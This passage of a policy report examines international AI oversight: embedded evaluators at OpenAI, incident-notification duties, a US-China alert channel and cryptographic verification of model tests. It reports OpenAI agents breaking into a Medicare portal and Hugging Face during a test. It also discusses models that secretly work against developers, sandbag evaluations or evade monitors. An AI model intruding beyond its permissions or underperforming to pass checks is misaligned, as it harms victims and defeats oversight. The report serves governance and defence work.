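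Of these assessors, the UN's scientific panel has the widest audience but the least access to AI systems. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research in an annual report, but they may not prescribe policy or cover military uses of AI. No single state can silence the panel, and its members include some of the field's best-known scientists. But they cannot enter a laboratory or require a company to provide a model, so they can assess an unreleased system only from what others choose to disclose.

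### The evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will work with its internal models and systems. In September, Anthropic had pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under a voluntary safety pact with the White House.

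| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
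| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Depending on the task, the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, which is more than any outside test of a finished product offers. METR, for example, can search the records of a training run for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed.

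Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes Apollo's rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

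That last rule is quite valuable because a published refusal, unlike ordinary silence, shows readers that Apollo had learned something it wanted confirmed, and they can draw their own conclusions.

Critics say that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before talking substantively, which would discourage most employees with something awkward to report. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.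 Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, also regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve individual members of some of the teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed.

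OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to meet other employees. This is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the pledge, because an employee can ask a colleague a question without first getting approval to speak to them.

Time also limits what assessors can do. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Four months should allow a more careful study. But OpenAI set the terms of all four agreements, the other organisations want to be invited back, and no law requires OpenAI to renew the agreements.

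### What reaches other governments

Other governments can read AISI's findings on Mythos and will be able to read Apollo's two reports on OpenAI. The published terms of the OpenAI programme include no promise to show any government the evidence that OpenAI has removed. Transluce's results on internal-only models will not become public, although outsiders know least about those models. The AI Office could use what it learns to protect people in all 27 EU countries, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict what it can pass on to anyone else.

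A government outside these arrangements therefore depends heavily on AISI, which can report only on the models that developers let it test. That government could ask AISI for more than the public summary, such as the tasks, the number of attempts and the records of failed runs. Britain might share these with an ally but would probably hesitate to give them to a rival, because a reader could learn how to carry out an attack from the records of a successful one.

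The IAEA's Board dealt with a similar problem in February 1993 by meeting in private. Governments that did not trust one another looked at the same pictures and sample results, and could question the experts who had produced them. A council on AI could write such a session into its agreement with an assessor, along with the right to choose some of the tests and a notice period before the host state can end access. Every member would then hear the evidence from the people who had collected it, even if the public report left some of it out.

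## Duties to warn others about incidents

Incident notification is the duty or practice of promptly telling others that a system has caused serious harm or nearly done so. Assessments usually take place on agreed dates, but an accident can happen at any time. Reporting an incident is more urgent than reporting a capability because other members may already be exposed. If a developer waits a month to tell a council that its model can find flaws in banking software, banks lose a month of preparation. But if an agent has already used such a flaw to get into one bank, it may be inside others too, and each week of delay gives it more time there.

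Delay can also make remedies useless. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, iodine tablets could protect the thyroid only if people took them before the radioactive iodine reached them or within hours afterwards. That iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so advice to avoid local milk was most useful in the first weeks. A late warning about a computer break-in may come after the evidence is gone, since many organisations delete detailed access logs after a few weeks or months.

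A warning about an incident can help even if it is crude. A hospital can search its logs for connections from certain addresses without knowing why an agent misbehaved. A false alarm might waste only a day's work. A council can therefore ask for warnings on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend a system.

### What a duty has to specify

A notification duty needs a trigger, the kind of event that members must report. If the trigger is actual harm, members will not hear about near misses, which may reveal the same fault before it hurts anyone. But the recipient will get more reports than it can read if members must report every odd result.

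The deadline needs a starting point as well as a number of hours. Counting from when the harm occurs would punish organisations that could not have known about it, while counting from when they find out gives them a reason not to look for harm.

The rules should also specify what a notice must contain, preferably separating a short first warning from a later account of the cause. The notice can go to the members at risk or to a central body that informs them. Members will be more willing to report if the information they share is protected, for example by a ban on publishing a flaw before it is repaired. The rules should also specify what the others may do if a member fails to give notice.

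### The nuclear convention and the health regulations

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion for more than two days. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening. Five months later, governments meeting at the IAEA in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

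The 2005 International Health Regulations require 196 countries to report dangerous outbreaks and other health emergencies to the World Health Organization (WHO).

| Element | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | An event that meets two of four criteria, or a case of one of four named diseases |
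| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event; it has 48 hours to assess urgent reports |
| Content | Time, place, likely cause, size of the release, weather, measurements and protective steps, with updates | Laboratory results, source of the risk, cases, deaths and control measures, with updates |
| Recipient | The states that may be affected and the IAEA, which informs the others | The WHO, which informs other states |
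| Protection | Recipients may use the information freely unless the notifier gave it in confidence | The WHO limits what it releases to other states until certain conditions hold, such as confirmed international spread |
| Silence | No special power for the IAEA | The WHO may use other sources, ask for verification and, if the state refuses to cooperate, inform others |

The four health criteria are whether an event has serious effects, is unusual or unexpected, is likely to spread internationally, and is likely to lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. A health ministry can answer these questions before it identifies the disease. A similar list would suit AI incidents, because an organisation often notices the harm before anyone understands the cause.

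The health regulations also require countries to report risks they find outside their territory. A country that discovers an imported case must tell the WHO within 24 hours, so the WHO may learn of an outbreak even if the country where it began does not report it. When the WHO asks a country to verify a report, the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

The nuclear convention requires states to report accidents at private as well as state facilities, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. A council on AI would likewise have to decide whether to require reports of incidents with systems used by armies and intelligence agencies.

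### How the two systems performed

During the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the plant's private operator had a legal duty to notify the Japanese government, and did so within an hour of the earthquake. Japan then informed the IAEA, as it was meant to. But the details came slowly, and within a week the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to ask for faster and fuller information.

The convention worked less well when no state admitted an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe measured ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The pattern of readings suggested a source in the southern Urals. The IAEA asked governments for information, but none reported an accident that could explain the readings, and Russia denied responsibility. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to endanger health, so a state could have argued that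 the duty did not apply. The IAEA also had no power to investigate a suspected source without the host country's consent.

The WHO's power to use other sources let it learn of the COVID-19 outbreak without waiting for China to notify it. On 31 December 2019 its staff in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and its headquarters picked up a report from ProMED, a public disease-alert service. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

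Information that only China had took longer to arrive. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but other countries, which needed the genome to develop tests, did not get it until a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January. China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. A recipient that watches the news can discover that an outbreak exists but depends on the informed member for most of what it needs to respond.

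The WHO was also slow. On 22 and 23 January, its emergency committee split over whether to advise declaring an international emergency, and the WHO declared one only on 30 January. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf later concluded that the WHO could have declared one by 22 January. The panel also found that many governments did little in February, even though they had already been warned.

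Honest reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the coronavirus variant later named Omicron on 24 November 2021. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Governments are supposed to justify such measures scientifically under the International Health Regulations, but the WHO cannot fine those that don't. A council on AI that wants early warnings should probably agree in advance which responses are proportionate, so that a member does not expect a single report to get all its companies' products banned.

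### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

At least 72 days passed between the intrusion and the warning. For at least the first month, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that period, because most deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Finding out sooner would have taken better monitoring or an inquiry from Australia. A deadline could have shortened the rest of the delay, which lasted between 10 and 40 days depending on when in August OpenAI found out. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out which files the agent had opened, but a one-line warning would have let Australia preserve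 its logs while the company investigated.

In July, the victim of an attack knew about it before the company whose agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, but for the next four days it did not know who. OpenAI did not connect its agents' records with the attack until 20 July, when it found that its agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them.

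A law that required only developers to report would have produced nothing until 20 July, and one that required only victims to report would have produced an account of the damage but not its source. A central recipient could have linked the damage to its source by sending the times, network addresses and commands from Hugging Face to every large developer and asking each to search its records within a day. The health regulations' verification request works similarly. A developer might object that it would have to search its logs for every online break-in, so the recipient would have to limit requests to attacks that showed signs of AI agents, such as thousands of coordinated actions in a short time.

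Both cases also show why the trigger should cover unreleased systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a duty limited to released products would not have applied to them.

### What the law requires today

Existing rules divide the duty between developers and victims in different ways.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
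| EU NIS2 directive on network security | Operators of important services | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National cybersecurity authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's emergency services office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | The state government |
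| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Regulators, police or the cyberspace administration |

China's short reporting deadlines apply to incidents above a set level of seriousness. They bind whoever runs the damaged network, so a Chinese hospital that an agent broke into might have to report within hours, while the agent's developer would have no matching duty under these measures.

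California's law might not have covered the Medicare intrusion even if the portal had been in California. It counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reading files on a health portal probably meets neither test. The law handles some other elements well. It requires the developer to state whether the incident involved internal use, exempts the reports from public records requests, and lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation.

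The European code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach linked to their model, two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, and longer for other harms. OpenAI's interval of at least ten days would have exceeded the five-day limit if the code had applied. Each period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the weeks before August would not have counted.

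No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator. President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report breaches and other incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

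### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. It took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began.

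The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* records that each account covers the channel in one sentence and promises a further exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". These are the same events if "SI" is just Trump's name for AI, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally could argue that no incident so far has involved it.

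In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described a direct channel for prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models. The word "serious" makes this narrower than either September text. His description also leaves a gap for models that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the model's developer might not know about it, and it is unclear whether Beijing would be expected to send a warning.

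EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that Bessent gave no starting date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Of the six elements of a notification duty, the public therefore knew only roughly what would trigger an alert, that it should be "prompt" (with no stated deadline), and that the two governments would receive it. The governments may have settled more in private, but companies would still need to know what to report.

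The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a clearer trigger in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. That trigger was easier to write than one for AI, because both governments owned the weapons and could list the events they feared most. An AI agreement might start with a similarly short list of incidents, such as an agent breaking into the other country's power grid or the theft of a frontier model's weights.

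Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against AI risks, while Trump told the APEC leaders he opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both leaders meant it, neither country could easily show later that the other had broken it.

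The promised exchange had not yet happened at that point. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives its date as 27 November and says officials were arranging it through the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, wants the two sides to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a discussion would be useful but would not replace rules on incidents, because a model can cause harm during testing.

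Running the channel through the trade talks gives it powerful sponsors, since Bessent and He can reach both leaders, but it also exposes the channel to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An incident channel would have to keep working during such quarrels, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

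### When companies need not tell their government

Like the consultant Paul Triolo, Lee and Hedlin argue that the channel depends on companies first reporting incidents to their own governments. The Fukushima accident supports their argument. Japan could pass on the news quickly partly because the law required the operator to report the accident.

Unlike the American government, the Chinese government has broad authority over its companies, but several agencies share oversight of AI, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records. A Chinese company might therefore tell one ministry about an incident, while the officials who run the channel never hear of it or don't understand how serious it was.

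The objection is weaker if it means the channel could carry no warnings until both countries have new laws. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion, and a government can also learn of incidents from victims, its own security services or voluntary reports. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government quickly about serious jailbreaks. The health regulations took effect in 2007 and gave countries five years to build the surveillance they needed to meet their duties. Many missed that deadline, but the system produced warnings in the meantime.

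If companies report incidents only voluntarily, Beijing or Washington would learn very little from not receiving an alert. Suppose a reportable incident happens in one month out of ten, and each government passes on to the other 90% of the incidents it hears about. If companies report 90% of incidents to their government, a month without an alert lowers the other government's estimate of the chance of an incident from 10% to about 2%. If reporting is voluntary and companies report only 30%, the estimate falls only to 7.5%. An alert would be equally useful in both cases.

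New laws would also have limited reach over models that anyone can download, because their developers often cannot see how people use them. Most reports about those models would have to come from victims and from the companies that host the models.

Some preparation needs no legislation. The IAEA runs regular exercises under the nuclear convention, in which it sends messages to test how quickly national contact points respond. The United States and China could each name an office that answers at all hours, agree on a one-page form, and send each other unannounced test alerts. They could also agree to answer questions about incidents the other side has noticed, even when their own companies have reported nothing.

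## Proving a claim without revealing the system

When a government answers a question about its own AI system, the other members still have to take its word. It could prove much more by handing over the model's weights, but anyone who has them can run the model without its safeguards, and a thief might steal them from the new holder. The council also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for outside testing protect only the developer's secrets.

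Several tools from cryptography and chip design let two parties who distrust each other establish one agreed fact while revealing little else.

### Fingerprints, sealed chips and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment stops a member from changing its story later. A publishes a hash of a file, the kind of fingerprint that Anthropic gave for the unrepaired flaws that Mythos had found. A standard formula produces it, so anyone who later receives the file can compute the fingerprint again and compare the two, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. A could commit to a model's weights in this way, or to each test record on the day of the test. (If the secret is easy to guess, such as the single word "dangerous", A has to add a long random number first, or the others could simply try the likely words.)

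Hashing takes very little computation, and software companies use it every day. But it shows only that a file has not changed, so A can commit to four test records without disclosing a fifth.

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both parties can check this signed report, called an attestation, before sending in anything secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine's owner and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection, and puts the extra computing at less than 5%.

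Companies already sell chips with enclaves, but their security record is mixed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave products. Frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them, mainly because they did not yet work across several chips at once.

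A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose A wants to convince a colour-blind colleague that two balls differ in colour, without telling her which is which. She hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, A would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

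A could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer, without revealing the weights or relying on a sealed chip. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it is impractical today for long tests of a frontier model. Some designs for zero-knowledge audits also assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so they don't keep the council's questions secret.

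*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) argues that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a program ran correctly, but not what its results mean. It proposes putting an AI auditor inside an enclave to read private files and answer true-or-false questions about them. The council would then have to trust the auditor's judgement. *INTCC* (2026) combines an enclave with a zero-knowledge proof for the narrower purpose of showing that recorded work complied with agreed policies.

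A keeps records of what its computers did, and a checker re-runs a random sample on other machines to see whether the results match. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. The same number of checks has only a 0.3% chance of finding a single false record among a million, so sampling is much better at catching large-scale cheating than at finding one decisive lie.

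The re-run needs only a fraction of the original computing, but A must store all the records, and both sides need a data centre they trust. AI computations also don't always give the same output twice, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could exploit that tolerance.

### A sealed test, step by step

Suppose the council of five wants to run its own test on A's model. It could combine these tools as follows.

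1. A computes a fingerprint of the model's weights and of the software that runs it, and gives it to every member. A then can't swap in a tamer model without the others noticing.
2. The other four write the questions and the scoring rule in secret and give A a fingerprint of both, so they can't change the test after seeing the answers. All five agree on what will leave the facility, for example a pass or fail on each of 20 parts of the test.
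3. Both sides inspect the facility. In an arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the council's side supplies and guards the computers, so A can't tamper with the results. A's side controls the cables and doors and searches people on their way out, so the council can't take the model.
4. Each member checks the signed report of the software that the computers are running. A sends in the encrypted weights, the others send in the encrypted test, and the facility computes both fingerprints again to confirm that they match.
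5. The facility runs the test and keeps a sealed log of every question, answer and random number.
6. A's guards let out the 20 agreed results and nothing else.
7. The council picks entries from the log at random, and a separate set of machines inside the facility repeats them. If 1% of 10,000 logged answers were false, 300 checks would find at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would be 26%.
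8. Both sides watch the staff wipe the machines. Inspectors can later compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model A actually uses.

The last step matters because A could pass the test with one model and deploy another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running both the evaluation and the later deployment inside enclaves that report the fingerprint automatically.

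All this ensures the result is genuine, but it doesn't make the test more accurate. If the council used the independent test from the earlier examples, three in ten dangerous systems would still pass.

### The trials so far

In 2024 Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the privacy-software non-profit OpenMined rehearsed part of this procedure. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied questions about biology, and an enclave was meant to hide each from the other side. The evaluation took under two hours. But neither side had a real secret to protect, because the model was GPT-2, which was old and public, and the questions were a sample of only five rows from a public dataset.

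They also report what they believe is the first trial with real secrets on both sides. Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model it had released in 2025, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. In another test, the non-profit institute AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. This test ran on a single NVIDIA chip in Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers.

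The trial showed that an outside tester can test a company's private model with secret questions without receiving the weights, but its security would not satisfy a suspicious rival. Google found it too hard to rebuild the model entirely from open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. An enclave is also supposed to protect its users from the machine's owner, but here Google owned the machine, had developed the model, and ran the services that signed and verified the enclave's attestation.

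Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. Their next step is to make the method work across many chips, which the largest models need.

### What a pass leaves open

The model may not have shown its full ability in testing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that secret test questions make it harder for a developer to train a model to do badly on particular tasks. They don't help if the model underperforms on a whole subject, or if the testers lack the prompts and tools it needs to perform at its best.

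Suppose half of the dangerous systems that would otherwise fail the council's test pass it by underperforming. Of the 60 dangerous systems in every hundred, 39 would then pass instead of 18, along with 36 safe ones. A system that passed would have a 52% chance of being dangerous, so the council should suspend it, even though the facility worked perfectly and nobody falsified anything.

Testers could reduce this problem by briefly retraining the model or studying its internals, but either method needs far more access than asking it fixed questions. Both sides would have to approve more complicated code, and more information might have to leave the facility. Scher and Thiergart guess that a way to prove testers have drawn out a model's full ability is one to five years away. They add that such proof "may be impossible" for sufficiently advanced systems.

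A could also submit last year's model while its engineers use a stronger one, because the fingerprint identifies only one file. Searching A's other computers for a file with a different fingerprint would not help much, because nobody knows the hidden model's fingerprint.

The test also cannot show what A intends, since A can use the same weights to answer customers' questions and to attack a foreign network. Inspectors who monitored every use could detect some attacks, but only after the attacks had begun.

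### Chips and abilities

The council can look for a stronger model indirectly, because training one takes a great deal of computing and inspectors can count the chips. The easiest claim to verify is probably that a data centre is switched off, since inspectors can check its power supply or look for heat.

If the data centre is running, the council can subtract the work it has verified from the work the chips could have done. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 chips run for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and inspectors confirm 840,000 of them by re-running samples. If a forbidden training run needs 300,000 chip-days, the unverified 60,000 are too few. But five such data centres working together would have enough, and this one would have enough alone if better methods cut the requirement to 50,000. Developers also repeat some calculations to save memory, so an honest training run can use more computing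 than its size suggests, and a cheat could pass off extra work as this repetition.

Power readings alone are weak evidence of what chips are doing. The start of a large training run can cause a sudden jump in power use, but an operator could add servers slowly to avoid it. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as ordinary use for perhaps 20% extra cost, which a state determined to cheat could easily afford.

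They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between small groups of chips. The groups need to exchange little data to answer users' questions, but usually need to exchange a lot to train a large model. They rate this limit as feasible within a year using existing technology, though new methods of training over slow connections may defeat it.

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute fingerprints of all the traffic, and inspectors could later demand a random part of the original data and check it in a separate, protected facility. A could still hide a training run, but would find it hard to send the results out through the monitored cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

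None of these methods can find a data centre that A has never declared. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. But millions of AI chips already exist, and nobody has kept a central record of their locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a more recent survey of methods for tracking and controlling chips, leaves out consumer graphics cards. It also considers only whether each method is technically feasible, so a method that it finds promising could still fail if a state won't accept inspectors.

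Claims about ability are harder to verify than claims about computing because no instrument measures ability directly. The amount of computing and the training data give only a rough idea of what a model can do. One success in a test proves that a model can do something, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly, or that it underperformed on purpose. A state can therefore prove its model's strength fairly easily to impress a rival, but proving a weakness to reassure a council is harder.

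People can also disagree about how to interpret a genuine result, as with METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. A sealed facility could have proved that the runs took place as recorded, but it could not have shown which figure to use.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues do not expect any one method to be enough. They divide the problem into four questions: whether A has described its declared computing accurately, whether that computing follows the rules, whether A's known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether A has hidden data centres. If A wants to cheat, it will look for the question that inspectors are least able to answer.

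They then propose six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions if fully built. The table's last column gives Scher and Thiergart's late 2024 estimates for the most similar mechanisms, except for national intelligence.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Flaws in the chips may be impossible to repair | 1 to 4 years |
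| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, and checkers compare it with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware | 2 to 5 years |
| Sensors outside the chips | Sensors measure power use, and checkers re-run part of the declared work | Imprecise, and needs a data centre both sides trust | 1 to 2 years for sensors, 1 to 5 for re-running |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Fails if the few people who know are loyal | Under 1 year |
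| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about agreed topics | Staff may lie convincingly | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other members can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

These estimates are optimistic because they assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of their figures. They think a data centre that both sides trust, such as the one in the sealed test, would take one to six years. Google's trial took place about two years into their range for enclaves. It showed that an enclave can run a small commercial model, but did not show that an enclave can withstand an attack by a government.

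Both reports assume a much more dangerous opponent than the trial did. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that keeps the chips in its own buildings and may spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. Baker and colleagues add that chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies might all help their government to cheat. China would have little reason to trust an attestation that relies on American chips and an American cloud company, and the United States would object to one that relies on Chinese equivalents. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing insecure chips with four million new ones would cost $120 billion.

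This makes devices outside the chips more attractive, because engineers can add some of them to existing data centres and states can build them jointly. It also makes the human layers valuable early on. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini credited 1,254, any of whom might notice a violation. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, which would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying all at once, so the six layers are less independent than they seem. Such a group could also become smaller as AI takes over more of the programming.

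Baker and colleagues published their report as a working paper, before formal peer review. It deals mainly with activities that use thousands of chips for several months, such as training frontier models. A small group running a few copies of a dangerous model could escape most of the layers.

### Whether inspection would leak secrets

The informed member's strongest objection is that inspectors might learn things they have no right to know. Coe and Vaynman showed how this fear can rule out an arms control agreement. In AI inspections, a network tap might contain a hidden transmitter, a test might include questions to the model about its maker's secrets, and human inspectors can't forget what they have seen.

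The main reply is that both sides can limit how much information leaves. The 20 passes and fails in the sealed test contain at most 20 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains eight trillion bits, so stealing it through the results would take 400 billion tests. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same idea to their device, which would send the inspectors only fingerprints. A piece of glass would split the light in the outgoing cable so that A could see everything the inspectors received. Baker and colleagues also suggest replacing human auditors with AI auditors once the AI is reliable enough, because operators can wipe its memory after the audit.

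This reply works well for the weights, which are valuable only in bulk, but less well for small secrets. One bit can reveal whether a model knows about a particular flaw in an enemy's power grid, and A can't object to questions it doesn't see in advance. The two sides could agree on a list of permitted subjects and have the software block everything else. They could also follow Scher and Thiergart's advice to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors have less to see by accident.

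The contents of the council's secret test can leak too. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018), an early proposal for secret tests between buyers and sellers of AI models, warned that people can learn about a test by comparing the scores of many products. If A submits fifty slightly different models and sees every score, it may work out what the questions cover. The council should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace some of its questions each time.

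A limit on the results doesn't help if the weights can escape through a flaw in the computers, so A's side also needs to control the cables and doors. A might still refuse to risk its newest model in a facility that nobody has tried to break into. The two sides could first use an older model and pay outside experts to attack the facility, to find its flaws before A has anything important there.

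## Shared ownership and control of powerful systems

Even in the sealed test, A owns the model and decides when to submit it. Joint control would go further, because several members would share both knowledge of the system and power over it. A council needs both, because members who know about a danger can only complain if they lack the power to stop the system, and they have no reason to use an off switch if nobody tells them about the danger.

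### The Quebec Agreement

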